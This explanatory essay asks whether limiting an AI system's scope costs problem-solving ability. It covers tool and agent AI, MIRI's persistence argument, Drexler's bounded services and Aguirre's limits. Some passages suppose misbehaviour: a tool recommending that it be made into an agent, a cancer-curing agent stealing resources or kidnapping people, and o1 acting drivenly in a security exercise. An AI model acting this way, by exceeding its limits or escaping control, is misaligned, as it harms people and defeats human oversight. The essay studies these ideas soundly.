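# Does limiting what an AI system may do also limit the problems it can solve for us?

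## What "scope" and "beyond human comprehension" mean

The scope of an AI system is the range of things it can deal with, or that people permit it to deal with: its subjects, its actions, the form of its outputs, how far ahead it works and how able it is. Developers and governments restrict scope mainly for containment, which means keeping a system's effects on the world within boundaries that people have set. Human experts have not yet solved many of the problems people most want solved, such as cancer or the open questions of fundamental physics, and some of the solutions may be beyond what a human mind can understand. People have to choose between safety and solutions to these problems only if solving them takes a broad, free-acting and vastly capable system, because limits would then make AI safer but useless for the hardest work.

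Arguments about this question mix up two claims. One is that a limit can never add ability, since the system could do the same things without it. The other is that a limit must take away ability that matters. Locking a cupboard never adds to what a cook can make, but it rules out a dish only if the dish needs something from that cupboard. So a person can accept the first claim and still deny that a particular limit does any harm.

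AI already produces results faster than people can absorb them. *Post-Comprehensible AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes new knowledge that almost nobody can understand and a public that increasingly depends on a few insiders. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI connected the same worry to safety. They warned that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, so that it reliably does what people intend, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

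### Five kinds of limit

People can restrict a system in at least five ways:

- Subject matter: a system learns to predict the shapes of proteins and nothing else.
- Permitted actions: a programming assistant may suggest changes to a company's software but cannot install them.
- Output channel: a system may reply only with a yes or a no.
- Time horizon: a system gets one hour for each task and carries no memory over to the next.
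- Level of ability: a developer stops improving a system once it reaches some agreed margin over human experts.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence here means a system far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

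Most of the field's standard terms describe which of these limits a system has. Developers train a narrow system for a single field or task. It can still outdo people at that task, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does at predicting protein structures and AlphaGo does at the board game Go. The only reason Genewein and colleagues don't call either system superintelligent is that each outdoes people in just one domain. A general-purpose model learns from material across many fields, and people can use it for many tasks. An agent chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Tool AI gives information or plans and leaves every action to people. An oracle answers questions, and its answers are meant to be its only effect on the world.

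Writers use these terms differently, and their definitions of "tool AI" vary most. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and uses "Tool AI" for controllable systems that do not combine high levels of all three. A narrow system that acts by itself could be a tool in Aguirre's sense, but not in the stricter sense used here.

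The scope of a model also differs from the scope of the job people give it. A clinic might use a general-purpose model solely to sort appointment requests. The job is narrow, but the model still contains whatever it learned about chemistry, law and computer security, and a different instruction can bring that knowledge out. A protein predictor has no such general knowledge and, as Aguirre points out, a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task. A limit on the job is therefore easy to impose and to remove. It may also reduce ability less than a limit on the model, because the clinic's model sorts requests well partly thanks to its broad training. Narrow models can serve broad jobs, too. A drug company can use a protein predictor for one step of a long programme and leave the rest to its chemists.

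### Four kinds of problem

"Beyond human comprehension" covers several situations, and people would need different things in each before they could rely on an answer. These needs depend on whether people can follow the answer once they have it and, if they cannot, whether anything else can confirm it. People can confirm that an answer is right without understanding it or knowing how it was found.

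In chess, people can at least partly follow answers they could not find themselves. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, taught itself to play far better than any human. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a book excerpt in *MIT Technology Review*, describes how the DeepMind researcher Been Kim had grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero by working through puzzles on board positions, with no verbal explanation. Their performance on the puzzles improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the machine's moves, though it is hard to say how completely. AlphaZero is about as narrow as a system can be, in subject and in permitted actions, but its narrowness did not make it less useful to the grandmasters.

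How much people can follow may depend on how much help they get. According to the same summary, Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

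In mathematics, a machine may be able to check an answer that people can't follow. A proof checker does this by confirming each step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI's agents proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" and yield infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the...*, reported that mathematicians were still unpacking the argument weeks later because they found it nearly incomprehensible. A proof can also be too long for people to read. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, runs to 17 million lines, according to an article that Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, links to. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep,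 would take more than six months. A severe limit on the output channel would not rule out answers like these, since the system only has to output a formal text. Whether the system needed freedom while it searched is a separate question.

Medicine has answers that only experiment or time can confirm. The mathematician Terence Tao has asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment from an AI if the treatment had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, but no human understood how the AI had found it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, recounts the example and the critics' reply that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course accept the treatment. A certificate can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions about the body, but only testing in patients can show whether those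 assumptions hold. The AI in Tao's example needs no permission to act, because doctors can run the trial, and they would still have to run it if the AI had no limits.

Finally, there are questions where nothing now known could confirm an answer. Suppose an AI produced a theory of which physical property makes a brain conscious, and the theory described what a bat experiences when it navigates by echo. A proof checker couldn't verify the theory without agreed axioms linking matter to experience. A better scanner wouldn't help either, because someone who looks into a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture, not the experience. We could test the theory to some extent against people's reports of what they feel, but bats can't give such reports. Even if an AI of unlimited scope gave the right answer and a tightly limited one didn't, nobody could tell which answer was right.

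### Is anything beyond human understanding in principle?

The point about looking into a brain comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, which argues that humans can never understand the link between brain and consciousness. McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, yet electrons exist. In McGinn's view, the property that explains consciousness is also real and natural, but humans cannot form the concepts needed to understand it.

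The possibility of closure follows fairly easily from the idea that minds are biological products with particular strengths and blind spots. To show that closure actually holds for consciousness, McGinn examines the ways people might discover the property that explains it. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but never with how those experiences depend on the brain. It is also limited to the kinds of experience a person has. Someone born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red, and humans cannot form the concept of bat experience that a theory explaining it would require. Studying the brain also fails, because the senses present things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain how a lump of tissue feels anything. Scientists do infer unobservable things, such as molecules, from what they observe, but McGinn holds that inference from physical data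 only ever leads to more physical properties, so it cannot reach the explanatory property either.

McGinn assumes that all human concepts of brain and mind come from perception and introspection. He concedes that mathematical concepts do not seem to, and suggests that a mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers might find the problem easy. He therefore distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could, and leaves open which applies to consciousness. Either way, he adds, much greater general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts the way we do. If he is right, the point may apply to AI as well. Genewein and colleagues list an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles to superintelligence, meaning that systems that learn from human concepts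 may be unable to discover new ones from raw data.

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, holds that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. The shortest version of his claim, in Nautilus, is that explanatory knowledge is universal. Dwarkesh Patel draws out the two parts of the reasoning in a podcast interview, *David Deutsch*. The part about hardware starts from the theory of computation. A brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run, and people can extend both with machines. If an alien or AI had special circuitry for concepts that humans lack, that circuitry would be a kind of computer too, and engineers could in principle build a substitute and connect it to a human brain.

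The other half concerns explanations. Deutsch says that calling a problem insoluble explains nothing without an account of why it is insoluble. Anyone can make such a claim, just as anyone can claim that Patel was replaced by a robot a minute ago. Logicians have given a proper account in mathematics by proving that many propositions are undecidable. Even undecidability would not put nature beyond our understanding, because if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could not calculate its values but could still write it down and study its properties. Deutsch admits that all this is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

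Several people dispute that being able to compute something means being able to understand it. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, accepts that any process is computable in principle but argues that computing something is different from having insight into it. A few lines of code generate the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, but nobody can picture it from the code as they would picture a circle. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly told Deutsch, in an interview excerpted in *Physicist David Deutsch has some interesting ideas* (2021), that he expected never to understand the distribution of the primes, whether or not mathematicians proved the conjectures about it. Deutsch answered that this was the wrong standard, but the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis now seem to support Cowen's remark.

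Others doubt that speed and memory are such minor exceptions. Patel questions whether people can expand them easily or without end. A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that any finite memory restricts the theories a mind can entertain, which amounts to a limit in kind. Deutsch likens belief in such limits to belief in magic, but the science writer John Horgan argues in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* that the expectation of unlimited understanding is what needs defending, because evolution shaped human brains for reproduction.

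Neither side's case is conclusive. Deutsch reasonably demands an explanation of why a problem would be insoluble, and McGinn, unlike most people who talk of human limits, tries to give one. But his explanation depends on a premise about where concepts come from, and he himself mentions an awkward precedent: John Locke thought the true science of matter would remain forever beyond us, and Locke seems to have been wrong. Deutsch's hardware argument shows that an extended brain could run any program, but Rees disputes whether the person would then understand what the program had worked out.

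This question matters less for AI than one might expect. If a problem is absolutely closed, no system, limited or unlimited, will solve it. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand whatever an AI discovers, but that may take decades of study or hardware that nobody has built. Until then, they need some way of checking answers they do not understand to decide whether to rely on them. Deutsch does not extend his optimism about people to narrow systems. He told Patel that no AI short of a general intelligence could have had the idea of the smartphone.

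That last claim is near the center of the dispute over limits, which has four main positions. Some people hold that every limit takes away some ability, and takes it away on exactly the problems where people most need help. Advocates of single-field systems, including Aguirre, reply that a system can far surpass people in one subject without having broad abilities or acting on its own. Advocates of tool AI and oracles would let a system have extensive knowledge of every subject, as long as only people act on it. Others would accept less capable systems, as in OpenAI's proposal to cap superintelligence relative to people. They grant that some solutions may come late or never, but think that staying in control is worth it.

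## The case that every limit costs some ability

The most general argument against limits is a point about sets. Take some problem, and let $T$ be everything an unlimited AI could do about it. Let $S$ be the part of $T$ that remains once people have limited the system, and write $v(x)$ for how good a result option $x$ would bring. Then

$$\max_{x \in S} v(x) \le \max_{x \in T} v(x)$$

because anyone choosing from $T$ can always fall back on the best option in $S$.

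The limited system does worse only if every top-scoring option lies outside $S$. Suppose $T$ contains four ways of predicting a protein's shape, with scores of 3, 5, 8 and 9. A limit that removes the 3 and the 5 leaves the best score at 9, while a limit that removes only the 9 lowers it to 8. So the argument proves that a limited system cannot do better than an unlimited one, but not that it must do worse. To prove that a limit makes a system worse at a particular problem, one has to show that every top-scoring option needs something the limit forbids.

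The essayist Gwern Branwen applies the same reasoning to agents and tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and calls it a "trivial proof". An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it matches the tool where actions are useless and can do better where they help. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from its exploration. Branwen also admits that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, so most of the essay tries to show that actions do help, first commercially and then in learning.

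### What agents are worth to their users

The commercial argument is mainly about speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision a trading program makes, improving the program can at most double its speed. As programs get faster and better, the person causes a larger share of the delay and sometimes of the errors. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

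Users also tend to want an outcome more than advice about it, as drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions. Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual local circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Events so far have borne out the claim about pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists AI companies that spent 2025 promoting agents because customers and investors wanted them. But the speed argument depends on how much of the total time the human takes. In share trading, the human may take most of it. In a drug programme that spends years on trials, a scientist who takes a day to approve each month's plan delays the work by about 3%, and the plans may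 be as good as an agent's.

The subset argument also depends on everyone scoring the options the same way. Branwen cites YouTube's switch from a system that predicted the next video to one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of its developers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them what they already knew. YouTube gained by its own measure, but viewers might score the change differently, so a limit that hurts a company could leave its customers no worse off.

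### Why choosing helps a system learn

Branwen's more original argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, the job that tools are supposed to do. A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Most examples teach it little, because it would already have predicted them correctly, and a single example from an unfamiliar region may teach it a lot. Branwen finds such choices at every level of a system's workings:

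- During a computation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep working.
- During training, a program can pick the most useful examples from a collection and adjust how strongly the network responds to each error.
- Between training runs, another program can search for a better design for the network.
- When the existing data run short, a system can ask for particular new examples or run an experiment to produce them.

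Two of Branwen's examples show what goes wrong without such choices. A system couldn't learn to grip an object from a collection of random robot-arm movements, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements and the collection would probably contain no successful grips. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts will learn to grip. Expert examples can also leave gaps, because good Go players avoid certain terrible strategies, and a program trained only on their games may not know how to respond when an opponent uses one.

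DeepMind's AlphaGo first reached the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that this pattern will spread, and that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They also think that the knowledge available from human data is nearing its limit in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025).

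This is good evidence that choice helps, but weaker evidence that limits hurt, because Branwen counts almost any choice as an action. He includes concentrating on part of an input, for example, which people who want to confine AI have no reason to forbid. An oracle that may only answer yes or no can still think for longer about hard questions. Of the choices in the list, only asking for new data and running experiments require anything outside the computer. Even AlphaGo explored on simulated boards, where it needed only the freedom to try any legal move.

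Branwen also notes that systems that make more of their own choices are harder to build, can require much more computation to train, and use up data in learning how to choose. Branwen expects them to win in the long run, as computers and datasets grow, but a developer with a deadline may do better with a more limited system.

### How much freedom does a good choice need?

A small example shows how much a learner can gain by choosing what to test. Suppose 1,000 samples of a drug are arranged in order of strength. Those below some cut-off don't work and the rest do, and each test labels one sample "works" or "doesn't". A learner that can choose which sample to test starts with the middle one. If it works, the cut-off is at or below it, and if not, the cut-off is above it. Either result rules out about half the possible positions for the cut-off. There are 1,001 positions, counting the two ends,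 so ten tests chosen this way are enough to find it.

The learner can locate the cut-off exactly only once it has the labels of the two samples on either side of it. If the labels come in random order, the later of those two arrives on average two-thirds of the way through, at $2 \times 1{,}001 / 3$, or about the 667th label. The gap between random and chosen labelling widens as the problem grows. Sanjoy Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a version in which random labelling needs a million labels and choosing needs about 20.

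The example slightly overstates the advantage of choosing what to label, because it requires finding the exact cut-off. A hundred random labels would usually narrow the cut-off to about 20 possible positions, which may be all a doctor needs. Choosing would still achieve this with about six labels.

So choosing which samples to test can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the learner in this example only follows a simple rule, which is to test the middle of what remains. It has no goals beyond the search and controls nothing except which sample comes next. A technician can carry out the tests and report the results, and the number of labels will still be ten. Having people carry out every action takes longer but loses no information.

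An even smaller freedom brings most of the benefit. Suppose the samples again arrive in random order, but the learner can skip any test whose result it can already infer. If a weak sample works, there is no need to test a stronger one. A sample ten places from the cut-off needs a test only if it arrives before the nine nearer ones on its side, which happens with probability 1/10. With the cut-off in the middle, adding up $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/500$ for each side gives about 14 tests in all. The learner still has to wait for hundreds of samples, and it can only choose whether to test each one as it arrives. Dasgupta describes an algorithm of this kind and finds it surprising that such a mild method can do so well. Branwen notes a similar effect in queues, where customers who can pick the shorter of two gain nearly as much as customers who can pick from many.

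Real problems are messier, and choosing which cases to label helps less when even the best available rule gets some cases wrong. In Dasgupta's bounds, when the best rule errs on a tenth of the cases and the learner wants to get very close to it, choosing reduces the number of labels by a factor of roughly ten, far less than the savings above. Choosing can also leave the learner with a worse rule. Dasgupta gives an example in which 90% of the cases lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, with two small groups between them. The learner's first few random labels all come from the large groups. It then keeps testing around its current guess, inside one of the small groups, and never looks at the other. Even with infinitely many labels, it would settle on a rule that is wrong in 5% of cases, when a rule with 2.5% errors was available. The remedy is a search rule that keeps considering every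 possible cut-off until a label excludes it, since a learner with wider powers and the same flawed search rule would make the same mistake.

Laboratories now use fixed search rules on real materials. A self-driving lab combines automated instruments with a program that picks each experiment based on earlier results. The program usually fits a statistical model to those results and tries the settings that the model rates as most promising or most uncertain. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared such programs with other ways of choosing experiments. The other methods needed a median of 6 times as many experiments to reach a given performance, and this ratio tended to be higher when there were more settings to vary. In one simulation based on real data about palladium films, a program needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

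Most of these comparisons were with random choice, and chemists don't choose at random, so the advantage over a good chemist is probably smaller. Still, the figure is evidence against part of Branwen's argument, because these labs get much of the benefit of choosing their own data while working on, say, a single family of alloys. They are agents, since they carry out their own experiments, but they have very few permitted actions.

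Ross King, who worked on some of the earliest machines built to do science, thinks science suits systems with narrow knowledge. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he writes that a system working on a scientific problem mainly needs the direct scientific context, and doesn't need comprehensive knowledge of "vegetables, politics" and everything else. His robot Adam, which studied yeast genetics, represented rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. According to King, Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

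But people have to set up the search. The rule for finding a cut-off works only because they already know that the samples have an order and that a cut-off exists. King points out that a predictive model usually receives its problem, its training data, its measure of success and the form of its inputs and outputs from people, and doesn't necessarily identify which questions are worth asking or revise the concepts it uses. A central problem for discovery programs in the 1970s was how a machine could invent concepts its designers never specified, and King says it remains unsolved.

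*The Road to Wanting*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online resources, contrasts thermostats with wasps and connects the ability to handle a wide range of problems with a shift from following recipes towards learning from experience. If the hardest problems are hard because nobody knows how to frame them, a fixed rule won't be enough and the system will need freedom to reframe them. That freedom could still be purely intellectual, because a system that must hand its proposed experiments to a person can still redefine the problem.

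### Plans that call for an agent

The subset argument gives no reason to think the best option lies outside the limit. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, offers one in *Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post he calls a "somewhat weaker argument" of a familiar type. Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most powerful. For almost any goal, then, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes.

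The plan need not make this explicit. It might have people copy the AI's software into a different design, or turn the tool into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, so that they act on its behalf. Branwen thinks something like this has already happened to Google Maps, the stock example of a harmless tool. Drivers change the traffic by following its directions, the company tests variations on its users to increase usage, and the results feed back into the service.

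A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that tools are passive by default, and that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would disobey by creating an agent that carries on. Another replied that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could obey by suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stopping. Both seem right, but about different instructions. A tool told to make a fixed number of paperclips doesn't need a successor, but a tool asked how to end malaria might well recommend one.

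If Armstrong is right about a given goal, people who refuse to turn the tool into an agent have to accept the second-best plan. How much they lose depends on how much work remains once the plan exists. If they want a mathematical proof, a tool that has found it can't improve the result by becoming an agent, because the written proof is all they need. If they want to rebuild a country's power grid, most of the work comes after the planning, and a tireless, brilliant manager would help a lot. Armstrong's argument doesn't show how far human managers would fall behind. One reply under the post grants that the real question is how far the toy example applies to real systems, and that answering it would take a much longer project.

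People could also ask for plans that don't use the AI as an agent, but this only helps if they can recognise such plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, another LessWrong post, imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. According to the post, most of the plans that might work would probably involve acquiring resources, often in ways that people would hate, even though the list doesn't specify who would carry them out. If so, banning the AI from acting leaves much of the danger in the plans, and reviewers have to reject many good-looking ones to stay safe. Cautious reviewers will also reject some harmless plans, so the ban and the review together may take away more ability than the ban alone.

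### Long problems and persistence

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, if built with present methods, to cause human extinction. He argues that an AI's ability to complete long and difficult tasks goes together with a tendency to keep pursuing a target whatever gets in the way. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes solving problems over a long period as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

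The world is large and full of surprises, so nobody can write down a complete plan for a long research project in advance. The right next step depends on how the earlier ones turn out. If a project consists of 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, a complete plan would have to cover $10^{20}$ sequences of results. Some results would also force a scientist to rethink the whole subject, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur, while the scientist only has to do it for the results that do. The practical solution is to have a person or system that reacts to each result and then turns back to the target. From the outside, a system that does this reliably looks as if it wants the target, though MIRI doesn't claim that it has feelings or desires like ours.

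Soares argues that an oracle asked for a plan to solve a long problem may find none or run out of time and memory. It may also answer with a plan whose main step is to run some other reasoning system. Otherwise, people have to keep giving it new observations and asking for the next step, which they probably won't understand. In that last case, Soares says, people depend on the oracle's goals as much as they would on an agent's, and calling it an oracle only makes them feel better.

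This rejoinder is about safety. As an argument about ability, it helps the other side, because it describes a limited system that can do the job. Each morning a scientist could tell the system yesterday's result and ask what to try next. The scientist supplies the persistence by coming back every day, and can change the target by changing the question. Such a project moves at a human pace but can go on for years.

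The quality of the advice is less certain. People could train a system like this by rating an hour of its work at a time on how well it seemed to serve some six-month aim. This takes much less time than waiting six months to see what happened. But it also teaches the system to propose steps that look sensible to people, and the most important steps in a hard project may not look sensible until later. Nobody has shown how much worse this would make the advice. Soares also allows for exceptions such as cancer, which might be solved by a huge amount of rapid trial and error, without a system that reasons through each surprise.

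Even if Soares is right about persistence, the system may not need broad scope. MIRI's own example is the chess program Stockfish, which relentlessly plays to win, changes its tactics as soon as an opponent interferes, and lays long-term traps, but only on a chessboard. MIRI uses Stockfish to show that pursuing a goal isn't sufficient for superintelligence, though "very close to necessary". The example also shows that a very persistent system can have a very narrow subject. Soares's argument therefore counts against limits on time horizon, such as wiping a system's memory every hour, and against training a system to give up easily. It gives little reason to oppose a limit on subject matter unless the problem itself involves other subjects, as large practical projects tend to do.

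Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book and its online resources. They write in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". A screwdriver stops turning screws when someone puts it down, and developers might try to build AIs that likewise do what people ask and nothing more. But they say that when AIs have acted a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder. They argue that harder work, such as developing medical cures, will require more initiative, so companies will train for more of it. They again define "wanting" by behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, it means reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and staying focused.

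They also think the initiative appears whether or not anyone asks for it. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* cites OpenAI's o1 model, which behaved in a driven way during a computer security exercise although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. If training on hard problems produces drive as a by-product, a company can't simply choose to build a system that is both brilliant and passive.

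"In tension with" is a weaker claim than "incompatible with". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could in theory build an AI that only extended its user's will, though they call this a delicate and difficult challenge. Their argument is also mostly about temperament, which is only one thing that people might limit. A company can train a very driven system and then give it no internet connection, no money and a single protein to work on. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about whether such a system would stay within those limits, which is a serious question. But if it did, it could still apply its drive to the protein.

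### When the larger set does not contain the smaller one

The subset argument works perfectly for a limit on a finished system. For example, the clinic loses no ability by lifting the restriction on its appointment-sorting model. The argument works less well for limits that developers impose before training, because a broad model may not be able to do everything that a narrow model trained on the same budget could do.

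Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. A system that learns only about proteins uses all 100 on them. A system that learns about 20 fields equally uses 5 on proteins and 95 on the other fields. Some of what it learns about those fields will carry over to proteins. If a unit used on another field is worth half a unit used on proteins, the broad system has the equivalent of $5 + 47.5 = 52.5$ units, and it will probably be worse at proteins. The subset argument still applies to the developer, who could have built either system, but not to the systems themselves, because neither can do everything the other can.

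An AI system can also master a narrow subject with little training time. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, as evidence that AI can pass the human level very quickly. In three days, it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without seeing any human games. But Go has clear rules and an automatic score, and a computer can generate as much practice as the system needs.

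The result of this invented example reverses if either assumption changes. A field may have so little data that the last 50 units spent on it teach the system almost nothing, while broad training continues to help. Budgets are also rarely equal, because a general-purpose model has many more paying customers. With 200 units, the broad system in the example has 10 for proteins and gains the equivalent of 95 from its other training, so it overtakes the specialist. Limiting a system's subject matter can therefore add ability when money is the constraint and the field has plenty of its own data, but it reduces ability when the field is short of data or when breadth attracts much more investment.

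### Results that people do not use

The subset argument also compares the best results each system could offer, but people benefit only from results they adopt. Suppose an unlimited system produces results worth 100, but people can't tell which to trust and adopt only 30% by value. They gain 30. A limited system produces results worth only 60, but people understand what it can and can't do and adopt 90% by value. They gain 54, so the limited system benefits them more even though it is worse at solving problems.

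These numbers are invented, and others would favour the unlimited system. If the limit excludes the most valuable discoveries and the limited system's results are worth only 20, then 90% adoption yields 18, less than the 30 from the unlimited system. The example also assumes that limits earn trust and that people withhold it when they should. Branwen doubts the second assumption. The more people use a tool, the less they check it, as when drivers follow directions without looking at the road signs. People who adopted every result from the unlimited system would gain the full 100 if all the results were sound, but could lose far more than that if a few were dangerous.

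The commercial pressure Branwen describes also works against caution. A company that adopts 80% of the unlimited system's results and gets lucky will outcompete one that waits for results it can trust. This pressure may raise adoption without making the results more reliable. A way of checking the answers would raise adoption by letting people tell which results to trust. In the example, the unlimited system comes out ahead again once people can confidently use more than 54% of its results.

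## The case for systems that excel in a single field

Limiting a system to one subject doesn't make it worse at solving a problem if one of the best ways to solve it lies within that subject. Advocates of single-field systems think this is true of most problems people want solved. A protein's shape depends on chemistry and evolution, so knowing contract law wouldn't help a system predict it. Narrowness doesn't limit skill either. Programs that play Go, chess and poker beat every human, and Aguirre thinks developers could probably do the same for nearly any "discrete well-defined task". They need a score that measures success, and training then raises that score past the human level if there is enough data and computing power.

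The case for narrow systems depends heavily on tasks being "discrete" and "well-defined". Predicting a protein's shape fits that description because experiments reveal the right answer, but curing cancer is really thousands of tasks, and nobody can score an attempt at the whole for years. So the case also requires that people can divide big problems into suitable tasks and combine the results. Aguirre leaves most of the combining to scientists. He points out that the world already has nuclear physicists, and that they need better tools more than they need an AI to replace them.

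### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre locates the danger where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet. Autonomy here means independence of action, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at mental tasks. Humans are so effective because they combine all three. An AI that combined them at or above the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control it. A system that lacks one of the properties can still be very useful:

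- A self-driving car acts by itself and may drive very well, but can do nothing else.
- An oracle could answer hard questions on any subject while people take all the actions.
- A personal assistant of modest ability could run many kinds of errands unsupervised.

Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the properties, such as a program that bids in auctions or AlphaGo. Systems with two would need serious management. By law, developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary liability rules. He also proposes capping the computation behind any model at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. By his figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and AlphaFold took about a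 100,000th of that. AlphaFold could therefore have used about five million times as much computation and still met the cap.

Aguirre notes several weaknesses in the scheme. A narrow and passive system can still be dangerous, and he would put an expert AI in virology under stricter rules than its narrowness suggests. The properties also tend to rise together when developers try hard to increase any one of them. Some tasks that sound narrow require broad knowledge, as with a self-driving car, which needs to know a good deal about the world to cope with rare situations on the road. One remedy he mentions is to spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. This might give a model superhuman skill in that range and roughly human ability elsewhere, which would make it specialised but no longer narrow.

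He also concedes that cures would take longer without broad superhuman systems, and calls this "a real cost". He accepts the delay because people can build such systems later, once they know how to do so safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how limited systems could handle an unlimited range of problems. It treats AI as a collection of services. Each performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some develop new services. Drexler argues that together they could do everything people might want from a single general agent, without any one system needing to pursue broad goals of its own.

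Drexler's main example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is finished. He would let the translator know far more than any human, because a knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations. He expects training that rewards both quality and efficiency to confine it to translating, since computation spent on anything else would be wasted. So his services may have very broad knowledge despite their narrow tasks, whereas AlphaFold is narrow in both respects. His expectation about training is plausible, but developers cannot yet inspect a large network and confirm that training has removed every other purpose.

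Drexler also discusses curing cancer, which Soares had used to show why broad goals are dangerous. An agent given that goal might steal resources, cover the planet in robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody in biomedical research treats curing cancer as one task. Some people develop techniques, while others run experiments, model cells, allocate money or treat patients. AI systems could take over these tasks one by one, and no system would need the goal of curing cancer. The law already requires people to approve experiments on patients, so he counts human oversight as part of the job. He thinks AI could make this oversight easier, for example by describing how a research plan would affect people.

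This shows that people can divide a big problem, since researchers have already divided this one. It is good evidence about problems that researchers can solve by doing more and better work of the kind they already do, but weaker evidence about problems that remain unsolved because researchers divided them in the wrong way.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, well before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services instead of one inscrutable agent. But *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Drexler's report left out foundation models (large general-purpose models). The post's author had expected, after reading the report, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, but many of today's services are the same few general-purpose models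 with different instructions.

### Microsoft's "domain specific" superintelligence

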